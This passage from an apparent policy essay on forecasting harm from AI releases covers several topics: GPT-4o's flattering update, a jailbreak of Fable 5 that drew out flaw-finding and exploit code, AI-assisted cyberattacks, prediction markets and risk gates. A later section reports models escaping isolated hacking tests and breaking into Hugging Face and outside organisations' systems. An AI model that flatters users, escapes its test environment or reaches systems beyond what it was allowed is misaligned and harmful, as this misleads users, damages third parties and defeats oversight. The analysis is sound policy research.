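On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users excessively, and some of them posted examples of it endorsing dangerous decisions. OpenAI started withdrawing it three days later.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of ordinary users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results and later called this the wrong decision.

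Flattery was a known problem. Anthropic researchers had shown in 2023 that training a model on people's ratings can teach it to agree with them, and OpenAI had instructed its models not to in its guidelines. But nobody appears to have forecast how much more common flattery would be in this update. The user trial made matters worse because people often like being flattered, so a larger trial would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

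Replaying old conversations with the new version might have caught the change, because flattery was common enough to appear in a small sample. This would have worked only if OpenAI had a grader for flattery, or if an open-ended audit of the replies had noticed it.

### Claude Mythos and the June 2026 directive

In spring 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only a handful of organisations. It considered the model too disruptive for any existing safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Less than three months later, it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class.

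The implied forecast was that criminals would do serious damage if Anthropic made Mythos Preview public. It can't be scored because Anthropic didn't make the model public. The restriction may have reduced the risk by keeping the model from attackers and by giving defenders time to use it to find and fix flaws. If the restriction worked, there would be less evidence that the warning was right.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Three days later, a US directive barred foreign access to both, including by Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut out every user because it couldn't check nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*,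 called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

The government's letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to suspend access to a report by researchers at Amazon. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that led it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

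Anthropic said at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible and someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Testers from the company, the US and British governments and private organisations had spent thousands of hours looking for one without success. The prediction has no deadline, so no period without a universal jailbreak could prove it wrong. It also doesn't cover the event that led to the directive, which was a much narrower bypass.

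Anthropic then tested whether the bypass had given anyone a new ability. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws that, according to the report, Fable 5 had found. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If these results are right, the bypass added very little danger, but the results come from Anthropic, which wanted to put its product back on sale. Anthropic also reported that the government's AI testing centre had tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

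The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) says the Commerce Department reviewed national security concerns before the controls were lifted. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (*Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Enterprise AI World). Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards.

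The directive cut the observation period for scoring forecasts to about three days. Even if the June version of Fable 5 would have caused one serious incident a month on average, the chance of seeing none in three days would have been about 90%. The version that returned in July had an extra filter, so its record can't be used to score forecasts about the June version.

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious the bypass was. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with four criteria:

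- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily other people can find or obtain it.

If such a scale had been in place before 9 June, Anthropic could have forecast the chance of a jailbreak above a given level within 30 days. Anthropic has asked outsiders to criticise the draft.

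No public forecast seems to have anticipated the directive. The expert panel's question about government restrictions covered only a model's initial release. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some panelists who expected restrictions to come late argued that governments usually regulate deployment and use instead. What happened in June was closer to that kind of regulation than to a restriction on initial release.

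### Warnings about AI-assisted cyberattacks

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published some of the most checkable forecasts about harm from AI. They cover AI in general rather than a single model, but they usually give a date and use probability words with fixed meanings. On the British government's scale, "unlikely" means 25 to 35%, "highly likely" 80 to 90%, and "almost certain" at least 95%.

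The forecasts below come from the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), and its annual report of November 2026.

| Forecast | Probability | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks (2024) | At least 95% | January 2026 | Attacks rose, but AI's contribution is unknown |
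| Attackers will achieve more advanced uses of AI (2024) | 25–35% | Before 2025 | No widely known case by then |
| AI will increase attacks by improving existing methods, not by creating new ones (2025) | 80–90% | 2027 | Consistent with reports so far |
| Skilled criminals will focus on getting round safeguards on AI models and security-testing tools, to sell AI hacking as a service (2025) | 80–90% | 2027 | Largely happened |
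| Fully automated advanced attacks will be developed (2025) | 25–35% | 2027 | Depends on what counts |
| Attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure (2026) | 80–90% | 2028 | Open |

The most confident forecast is among the hardest to score. The NCSC handled 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, but nobody knows how many there would have been without AI. An agency that expected attacks to rise anyway could have made the same forecast with very little insight into AI.

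On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers using software made for testing an organisation's own defences, which they ran with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The FBI had also warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex, the most prominent of these tools. This matches the 2025 forecast about criminals and testing tools well, although a strict judge might want more evidence that the criminals were selling the results as a service.

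The rise came too late to support the NCSC's 2024 forecast, which covered the two years to January. AI agents were finding forgotten keys and unprotected systems faster. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen. These attacks differed from the ones people feared most when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, which would exploit flaws that only a very advanced model could discover.

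Three weeks before that report, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) said that British officials had still seen no rise in exploitation to match the growing number of flaws that AI was finding. Both statements can be true, because the officials' statement concerns newly discovered flaws and the later report includes attacks through old ones. But someone scoring a forecast as loosely worded as "more AI-enabled attacks by the end of October" could have judged it false on 3 November and true on 24 November.

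Some less formal warnings also did fairly well. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent software updates, as The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reported. By November, large suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months, not years. The rise in attacks began about three months later, but "transform" is too vague for us to judge whether the alliance was right.

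The NCSC forecast that fully automated attacks were unlikely. The spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 came close, since AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work and people stepped in at a few key decisions. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra in September 2026 may mean that the event has already happened if a demonstrated ability counts, but the public evidence is much less clear if the forecast means a real attack by criminals or a state.

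Organisations that followed the NCSC's advice presumably avoided some attacks, but nobody counts those. Most of the victims in autumn 2026 had not followed it, so this is another harm that people foresaw but did too little to prevent. The attackers' tools ran on cheap open models or on resold access. A developer that delayed one closed model would not have stopped the attackers using open ones, though better checks on its customers might have hindered the resellers.

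### The risks developers name and the incidents that follow

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) looked for the kinds of harm that developers tend to overlook, a pattern that single cases can't show. They examined 461,181 model cards, the short descriptions that developers attach to models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 9,668 of the cards, about 2%, contained any substantive statement about risk. Another 52,983 still had the site's template, with its request for risk details unanswered.

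The researchers used GPT-4o to extract 37,401 mentions of risk from these cards and sort them into seven categories. They sorted 869 entries from the AI Incident Database in the same way.

| Kind of harm | Share of developers' risk mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
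| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 2% |

Malicious use accounted for a share of the incidents more than five times its share of the developers' warnings. It made up 17% of the risks listed in academic and industry frameworks on AI risk, which was closer to its share of the incidents. Rao and colleagues think developers and framework writers both neglect fraud and manipulation because these harms depend on human behaviour, which is hard to predict.

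That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is rough. It matches categories rather than models, so it can't show that a particular developer failed to foresee what its own model did. Most of the risk mentions are copies, because developers often reuse another model's card. The incidents involve robots and search engines as well as the language models that dominate Hugging Face, and newspapers may be more likely to report a deepfake scam than a biased classifier. The largest AI companies also discuss misuse at length in their system cards, so the 4% figure probably doesn't apply to them.

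Even when developers mentioned a risk, they often described it too vaguely for any outcome to prove them wrong. The warning in one card was that the model "makes mistakes". In another card, for a video model, it was that the model "outputs realistic faces", which could refer to fraud, political deception, sexual abuse or no harm at all.

Jiao and colleagues studied 1,331 reported incidents involving children and assigned each one a main cause. They attributed 779 (59%) to how people or organisations deployed and governed the system, 297 (22%) to misuse, 196 (15%) to the model's own technical failures and 59 (4%) to the handling of private data. One example from the largest group is My AI, a chatbot that Snap put in an app popular with teenagers, where it discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

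The study concludes that testing a model isn't enough to anticipate the harms most often reported for children. A test that grades one answer at a time could easily miss a child becoming dependent on a companion chatbot over several months. But the study counted incidents and did not check how the systems involved had scored on any benchmark, so the contrast in its title is inferred from the causes of the incidents.

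Those causes are also uncertain. Two people coding the same incidents agreed only moderately on the main cause, so Jiao and colleagues treat these findings as provisional. They recorded only one cause per incident, although most had several. For example, the pupils in Almendralejo misused an app, but they could not have done so if its model had refused to undress people. Model tests may therefore be able to predict more than 15% of the harm. About 86% of the cases also come from the OECD's monitor, which contains duplicates and depends on news coverage.

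Both studies still suggest that forecasts based only on a model's behaviour are incomplete. A developer can test whether a model will edit a photograph or talk about sex, but to forecast incidents it also has to ask who will use the product, how old they are and what other people will build with it.

### How many predictions anyone can score

None of the seven releases (GPT-2, GPT-4, the GPT-4o update, Claude Opus 4, Grok's image editing, Mythos Preview and Fable 5) seems to have come with a public forecast of harm with both a probability and a deadline. OpenAI's later forecasts for GPT-5.4 had numbers and a measurement period, but they predicted how often graders would flag the model's replies, not how often people would get hurt.

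Two of the six NCSC forecasts can be scored now. The agency gave a 25 to 35% probability to advanced uses of AI before 2025, which apparently didn't happen, so the Brier score is between 0.06 and 0.12. It gave 80 to 90% to its forecast about criminals and testing tools, and if a judge accepts that this happened, the score is between 0.01 and 0.04. These are good scores, but two forecasts are far too few to establish skill. Three others have not reached their deadlines, and the remaining one has no agreed way to separate AI's effect from other causes.

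The seven releases are also a poor sample for estimating how often warnings come true. They became well known because something went wrong or because a company or government took an unusual precaution. Developers release many models each year that attract no such attention, and hardly anyone goes back to check the predictions in their system cards.

The same record of predictions can look excellent or useless, depending on whether we examine only the harms that occurred or all the warnings that were made. Suppose critics issue 1,000 warnings about new models, and 12 serious harms follow, 10 of which someone had predicted. People foresaw 83% of the harms, but 99% of the warnings came to nothing. The second figure is at least as important for a release decision, because the developer receives the warnings before it knows which of them will come true.

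A fair test would start with every model that the main developers released in a given year. Researchers would collect each statement about future harm from the system cards and from outside critics, and decide what would count as it coming true before looking at the outcomes. They would also record the precautions that followed each warning, so that a warning isn't automatically counted as a false alarm when someone prevented the harm. Most of the statements would probably be too vague to score, but it would be useful to know what share could be scored.

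## How would a forecast be turned into a release decision?

The simplest way for a developer to turn a forecast it trusts into a release decision is to compare the expected harm that a delay would prevent with the losses the delay would cause.

In an invented example, a developer can release a model now or spend another month on its safeguards. The delay would cost $200 million in lost sales and lost benefits to users. Forecasters put the chance that the model contributes to a $50 billion harm at 1% if the developer releases now and 0.4% if it waits.

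Harm avoided by waiting: (0.010 − 0.004) × $50 billion = $300 million  
Cost of waiting: $200 million

On these numbers, the developer should wait. If the month's delay removed only half as much risk (0.3 percentage points), it would avoid $150 million of harm, and the developer should release now. Waiting and releasing now break even at 0.4 points, so waiting is the wrong choice if the forecasters overestimated its benefit by more than a factor of 1.5.

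### How accurate the forecast has to be

No method researchers have tested is reliably that accurate. When OpenAI predicted rates of bad replies by replaying old conversations, its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and at worst by a factor of 21. Extrapolations from small tests to rare failures were within a factor of ten only 72% of the time. In the laboratory trial, the median forecast of how many novices would succeed with AI's help was about five times too high.

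The decision also depends on the difference between two forecasts, which is less certain than either of them. If each forecast could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the true risk would be between 0.67% and 1.5% for releasing now, and between 0.27% and 0.6% for waiting. The harm avoided by waiting could be anything from $33 million to $617 million. Errors matter less when the two forecasts share them, so forecasters should use the same method and assumptions for both options. For example, if both forecasts were 1.4 times too high, waiting would still be right.

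A rough forecast is good enough when the value of reducing the risk is much larger or smaller than the cost of waiting. If the harm would cost $5 trillion, the same cut in risk is worth $30 billion, or 150 times the cost of waiting. If it would cost $500 million, the cut is worth only $3 million, and the developer should release. But forecasters disagree most about the largest harms. For a human-caused outbreak in 2028, the middle half of the forecasts in the laboratory-trial study spanned a factor of 200, so even a 150-fold margin might not be enough to decide.

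### The case for fixed capability thresholds

These errors are the best argument for the capability thresholds that the main developers already use. A developer can test whether its model can carry out a cyberattack, but it can only guess how many criminals would use the model for one. It can also commit to a threshold before testing the model, which makes it harder to adjust the standard to suit the results.

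Abaluck replies that the capabilities a model has reached may be a poor guide to danger, and that tests may reveal them too late, after a dangerous change in an ability nobody was measuring. The laboratory trial supports the first point, since AI that did well on a written test gave no measurable help with laboratory work. But forecasters also failed to predict that result.

Thresholds don't remove the need for judgement about the future either. Ziosi and colleagues describe capability thresholds as the usual stand-in for criteria about risk, but someone still has to decide how much capability is too much. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's policy called for an argument that a model was "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. Such an argument is a forecast without a number. Capability tests can also be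 inconclusive, and *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives Claude Opus 4 as an example.

A threshold works better for deciding which models need a careful forecast than for making the whole release decision. The forecast can then help the developer choose between a public release, limited access and a delay.

### Testing a developer's predictions before release

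A regulator could also use forecasts to decide how far to trust a developer. *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (Chan, 2024) proposes "prediction evaluations" for this purpose. The developer submits a model with its test results, and the regulator designs new tests of the same kind with a wider range of inputs. The developer's staff then predict whether the model will succeed at each new task, working in a monitored room where they can't run it. The regulator runs the tests and compares the results with the predictions.

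If the predictions are little better than chance, the developer probably doesn't understand how its results carry over to new situations. The regulator could ask for more tests, require closer monitoring after release, or block the release until the developer's predictions improve.

Chance is a poor benchmark when most answers are the same. If a model fails 90% of the tasks, someone who always predicts failure will be right 90% of the time. Chan also suggests comparing the developer with people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size, which is a much better standard. OpenAI's first forecasts for GPT-5.4 would not have passed a similar test, because they did not significantly beat the assumption that nothing had changed since the previous model.

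A regulator should worry most about forecasts that make a model look too safe. But if it penalises only those, developers will overstate every risk. Chan would mark down weak reasoning and look for developers that consistently overestimate. Another solution is to ask for probabilities and score them with the penalty that Wu and Hilton applied to rare failures. It is heavier for underestimates, but developers still do best on average by reporting the probabilities they believe.

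The main advantage of this design is speed, because the regulator can score the predictions within days, before the model is released. Chan doubts that the design is always worthwhile, because the regulator could run more tests instead, and developers might all be equally bad at predicting. The design also measures only how well a developer predicts test results, which a developer could do very well without knowing how criminals or hospitals would use the model.

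### A forecast that triggers a pause

Abaluck's proposal gives forecasts much more power. An outside body would build several AI forecasters, called evaluators, on top of leading models. The evaluators would have read-only access to every major developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each would independently estimate the probability of specified disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if a developer's plans went ahead.

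If the probability crossed a threshold, the developer would have to pause work on its most advanced models while people carried out an audit. It could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period. The evaluator models would run in sealed environments that release only the probabilities, plus explanations for the regulator's files. Developers would not know which models were evaluating them, and would face penalties, possibly criminal ones, for hiding information.

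Abaluck would not let the system trigger any action until it had performed well against human forecasters. AI systems have since roughly matched the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but nobody has shown that access to inside information improves their forecasts. Abaluck suggests testing this with questions that resolve soon, such as when a company will release its next model and how that model will score on a benchmark.

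The proposal does not set a threshold. Abaluck says only that very high risks, such as a 10% chance of extinction within a year, clearly demand action. The decision also depends on how the evaluators combine different risks. Abaluck mentions using the largest as one option, but if ten unrelated disasters each had a 1% chance, the largest risk would be 1% while the chance of at least one disaster would be nearly 10%.

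A bigger difficulty is that a high probability of disaster would show that something should be done, but not what to do or how much a pause would help. In the decision about a month's delay, the developer needed to know that the delay would cut the risk from 1% to 0.4%. If the delay cut it only to 0.95%, it would avoid $25 million of harm at a cost of $200 million. Abaluck accepts that forecasts of what each response would achieve are more relevant in principle, but thinks they depend too heavily on the details of the response.

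### Markets on the effects of AI

Forecasts could also come from prediction markets. In *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026) propose that AI companies and donors fund markets on employment, wages and AI capabilities. Sponsors would reward traders who make it easier for others to buy and sell, in the hope that an active market would give people a reason to research the question. The proposal is meant to help students, employers and governments plan, not to decide whether a model is released.

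Its rules for a good contract show how hard it would be to set up a market on harm from one model. Anyone must be able to check the outcome, which excludes questions about what AI "caused". The data must continue to be published in the same form, the outcome must be too large for a trader to manipulate, and enough people must want to trade. The earlier question about a hospital attack does badly on most of these rules. It avoids the word "caused", but resolving it may depend on the developer choosing to publish what it knows, and a single criminal could bet on the attack and then carry it out.

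Existing markets are also a weak starting point. Asterisk (2026) analyzed Kalshi and its rival Polymarket up to March 2026 and put sports at about 90% of Kalshi's trading. The few dozen markets on AI were mostly about which company would have the best model on a given date, and Asterisk judged them too poor to guide any decision. A more encouraging result for six-month questions is that, among markets that lasted at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate.

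### How a conditional market works

For a market to be useful in a release decision, it would need a price for each option, as in Robin Hanson's proposal for government decisions. In the version in Hanson's 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, traders who bet on the rejected option get their money back.

A prediction market on an AI release could offer two contracts that each pay $1 if there is a confirmed hospital attack within six months. One is void unless the developer releases the model to the public, and the other is void unless it limits access. If the first costs 20 cents and the second 5 cents, public release appears to raise the risk of an attack by 15 percentage points compared with limited access.

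That reading may be wrong, because the decision itself carries information. Suppose a model is equally likely to have strong or weak safeguards, with these risks of an attack:

| | Strong safeguards | Weak safeguards | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | 2% | 30% | 16% |
| Limited access | 1% | 10% | 5.5% |

Traders don't know which kind of model it is. The developer will find out after trading ends, and will release the model publicly only if the safeguards are strong. A public release would therefore mean strong safeguards, so traders pay 2 cents for the first contract, compared with 10 cents for the second. These prices make public release look five times safer than limited access, although public release nearly triples the average risk.

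*Prediction Markets are Confounded* described this problem in 2015. Individual forecasters face it too, as in the earlier case of a company that releases only its safest models to the public.

### Whether the selection problem can be fixed

Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that the problem remains even if the market makes the decision. In the example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B either always lands heads (59% likely) or always lands tails (41% likely). Traders bet on heads for each coin, and the organisers flip the one with the higher price and cancel bets on the other.

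Coin A is the better choice, but a sensible trader will pay more for B. If other traders discover that B always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund, but if they discover that it always lands heads, the trader wins. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Dynomight describes a real market of this kind, in which B's type was revealed a day before the close. Traders had already bid B far above A by then. Dynomight also proves that no payout formula can fix this in general. Traders' beliefs about what would happen if the organisers rejected an option can't affect what they earn, because those bets are void.

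Hanson accepts that such prices are misleading, but attributes this to new information arriving after traders set a price and before someone decides. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he recommends letting decision-makers trade or publish what they know, announcing exactly when they will decide, and using only the prices from just before that moment. If the date is uncertain, the market can include waiting as a third option at each step.

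This is a good reply for decisions with a fixed date and few secrets, but AI releases usually have neither. Test results keep arriving until the last day, and the developer has commercial reasons to keep them private. Abaluck's evaluators would come closer to meeting Hanson's conditions than a public market would, because they would see the same information as the developer, but they would have to make their final forecast after the last test.

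Hanson also suggests rejecting about 5% of accepted proposals at random. If each rejection delayed a release by a month at a cost of $200 million, the average cost would be $10 million per release. That seems affordable, but a reader pointed out that random rejection would do little unless traders could bet specifically on the random rejections. In the example with strong and weak safeguards, the price for limited access would only fall from 10 cents to about 9.6, because most models with limited access would still be the dangerous ones. A contract on the random rejections alone would cost 1 cent. Comparing that with the 2-cent contract for public release would correctly show that public release adds one percentage point of risk for models with strong safeguards.

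It would reveal nothing about models with weak safeguards. To learn about those, the developer would sometimes have to release one on purpose.

### Forecasts about models that nobody releases

The same gap makes it hard to score forecasters. A forecaster who always predicted disaster would stop every release and never get a bad score, because none of the predictions would be tested.

The scored forecasts would also misrepresent the forecasters' accuracy. Suppose every model has a 1% risk, and forecasters say 0.5% for half of them and 2% for the rest. If the developer releases only models with a forecast below 1%, harm will occur twice as often as forecast. The forecasters would then look too optimistic, although on average they are slightly too pessimistic.

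*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always choosing the option with the best forecast may not reward honest forecasting, whichever scoring rule the organisers use. The standard solution is to choose partly at random, so that every option has some chance, and to give more weight to the scores for unlikely choices to make up for how rarely they occur. If a developer had a 1 in 100 chance of releasing a model it considered too dangerous, and did release it, the score for that forecast would count 100 times as much. That chance of release might be acceptable for a model that is rude to customers, but not for one that might help someone start an epidemic.

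*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of a proxy that can be observed whatever the decision is, which removes the need to choose at random. For an AI model, the proxy could be the result of an independent attack on its safeguards. Forecasters would have a reason to predict that result honestly, but the developer would still have to work out what it meant for real-world harm.

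### Total risk or added risk

A threshold also needs a baseline, which can be either a world with no advanced AI or the world as it is, with other companies' models already available. The second is the natural choice for a single decision, because a developer can't prevent harm that would happen anyway. But under that baseline, if two companies each have a model that criminals could use equally well, each can correctly say that its own release adds no risk once the other has released, even though there would be no risk from either model if both were withheld.

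In October 2025, at least six companies' policies allowed for comparisons with rivals' models, according to Williams, Dreksler and colleagues. OpenAI, for example, can relax its safeguards in response to a rival's less protected model only if it publicly acknowledges the change, stays more protective than the rival, and judges that the overall risk of severe harm won't meaningfully increase.

That last judgement is hard to make. A company often can't tell how capable a rival's model is or what safeguards it has. Criminals may not know that the rival's model is more useful to them, may find it hard to switch, or may get more from using both models than from either alone. The argument mostly fails for accidents. If a second chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, more people will receive such advice, however bad the first chatbot is. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues point out that an airline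 could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules by arguing that a competitor had killed more passengers.

Risk can also accumulate across releases. If each release is allowed to add up to 0.1 percentage points of yearly risk, 20 releases could add two points without any breaking the rule. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* notes that developers don't consistently specify which baseline they use, so outsiders may not notice the accumulation.

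*Marginal risk is BS* adds that with only three to ten leading developers, one company's share of the risk should be at least about a tenth of the total. If the total is far beyond what anyone would accept, a tenth of it probably is too. This assumes that the developers' risks are roughly equal and add together, which is more plausible for accidents than for misuse by criminals, who need only one good model.

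The right baseline depends on who is deciding. A developer should estimate what its decision would change, including whether rivals would lower their standards in response. A regulator can set rules for all developers at once, so it should limit the total risk and measure it from a fixed date.

### Staged release as a test

A staged release can test a forecast on a small group of users. Suppose a developer predicts that a model will give dangerous medical advice in 1 in 10,000 conversations. The developer decides to stop the release if reviewers find more than 15 cases in the first week, then opens the model to a small group of ordinary users, who have 100,000 conversations that week. If the forecast is right, reviewers should find about ten cases, and the developer will stop unnecessarily about 5% of the time. If the true rate is three times the predicted rate, the chance that the developer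 will continue is only 0.2%.

This works much less well for deliberate misuse. Criminals are unlikely to be among the trusted testers, and those who do get access may wait. An attack on a hospital may also take months to prepare, so a first month without incidents is little evidence that the wider release will be safe.

A developer can directly reduce the risk of cyberattacks by initially giving only defenders access to a new model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) models a race in which attackers look for a flaw and write code to exploit it, while defenders look for the same flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. The developer chooses how many weeks defenders have the model before attackers get it.

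The estimates for Claude Mythos Preview show why it matters who gets the model first. If both sides have it, attackers need about seven weeks on average to be ready, while defenders need about ten to ship a patch. Everyone then needs another nine weeks to install the patch. If attackers have only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, they need nearly 12 weeks, so defenders ship first on average. In the simulation with two flaws, the best head start was 24 weeks, which reduced attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 per week. Anthropic released a public model of the same class less than three months after Mythos Preview.

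The general argument is convincing, but 24 weeks is not a firm recommendation. Landolt and colleagues estimated the speeds of attackers and defenders by having GPT-5.1 play five security experts. They also couldn't observe the loss from delay, so they chose a value from the range in which the length of the head start is a real trade-off. The simulation also leaves out the possibility that attackers turn to another company's equally capable model, which would end the head start early.

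Staged release doesn't work as a test for models with downloadable weights. A developer can first offer the model through its own servers, but this only shows how people use it with safeguards in place, not what they will do once they can remove those safeguards. If the forecast is wrong, the developer learns this only after releasing the weights, when it can no longer withdraw them.

Proposals differ on whether to judge open releases against existing models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would apply the most intensive tests and outside audits to releases that surpass the best closed models, and lighter checks to those well below them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that judging each open release against earlier ones is a "slippery slope", because every release raises the baseline for the next. For severe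 harms, the warning is the stronger argument, because the baseline risk from closed models could fall if they are later withdrawn or better protected, but the risk from published weights can't be undone.

### Harm before the release gate

A forecast of harm after release would have missed some of the most serious AI incidents of 2026, because they involved models that were still being tested. In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test of their hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers. One of them was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so nobody would have made a release forecast for it.

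To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses in public products. This is standard in such tests, and it means a good forecast for the protected product may not apply to the version staff are testing.

Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Three organisations were affected. A configuration mistake had given the models internet access, although their prompts stated that they had none. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour.

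Six of the 141,006 runs contained an incident of this kind, or about 1 in 23,500. Forecasters rarely have a base rate for such incidents, and this one is rough because four of the six runs came from the same test. If the runs were independent, a pilot of 1,000 runs would have had a 96% chance of containing no such incident.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during tests before release, and that OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the day before OpenAI disclosed the breach, it described pausing another unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

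The law may have the same gap. The EU could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over these incidents in December 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. But lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

Abaluck's evaluators could in principle cover this period, since they would watch training and research as well as releases. A developer could also add its own gate before any test that lets a model act for a long time with its safeguards off. The developer would forecast the chance that the model reaches an outside system, given the network controls in place, and could score the forecast soon after the test. A stricter gate at public release would make the earlier gate more important, because if regulators respond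 to poor predictions by demanding more tests, as Chan suggests, developers will run more of the kind of test in which these incidents happened.

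## Can developers be trusted to forecast harm from their own products?

Most of these gates would rely on forecasts from the developer, which usually has better information than anyone else. It knows how people used its last model, what its unreleased models can do, and which safeguards failed in testing. But it earns money from a release, while hospital patients, scam victims and other outsiders bear much of the harm if the forecast is too low.

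A developer's private information can change the conclusion. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Results from the company's unreleased models rule that out.

Developers can also find mistakes that outsiders would never hear about. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in its safeguard classifiers for eleven months. It then revised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had expected mistakes at least this bad, but had not expected Anthropic to reveal them. A company that only wanted to look safe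 would have had little reason to publish this, though readers can't know what it left out.

### Why a proper scoring rule is not enough

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecaster cares about nothing except the score, and a developer cares about the release too.

Suppose a regulator allows a release only if the forecast risk of a serious harm is below 1%. The developer believes the risk is 3%, would gain $100 million from the release, and reports 0.9%. Its expected Brier score gets worse by the square of the misreport:

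(0.03 − 0.009)² = 0.021² = 0.000441

The regulator could attach money to the score, but to cancel the gain it would have to charge $100 million ÷ 0.000441, or about $227 billion per point. The logarithmic score punishes the lie more heavily:

0.03 × log(0.03 ÷ 0.009) + 0.97 × log(0.97 ÷ 0.991) = 0.0153

This brings the charge down to about $6.5 billion per point, which is still far more than any regulator is likely to impose. At that rate, a developer that reported 0.9% would pay about $7.8 billion more than an honest one if the harm happened. If the harm didn't happen, the developer would get a better score than an honest one, worth about $140 million, on top of its profit from the release. It would therefore gain from lying 97% of the time, which might appeal to executives who expected to leave before anything went wrong.

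Lies are even harder to deter when the true risk is close to the gate. If the developer believed the risk was 1.1% and reported 0.9%, each point of the logarithmic score would need to be worth about $480 billion to deter the lie.

The developer's record would not quickly reveal that it understates risk either. If it released 20 models that each carried a 3% risk, there would be a 54% chance of no serious harm, and its forecasts of 0.9% would look accurate. A regulator could check whether many forecasts fall just below 1%, since honest forecasts would be unlikely to cluster there, but this check would require far more forecasts than one developer makes in a year.

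### How to get under the gate without lying

A developer can also produce a low number by choosing what to forecast. Suppose it believes there is a 3% chance that its model will contribute to a serious harm within a year, and that the risk is constant over the year. In this invented example, each of the following choices would get it under a 1% gate:

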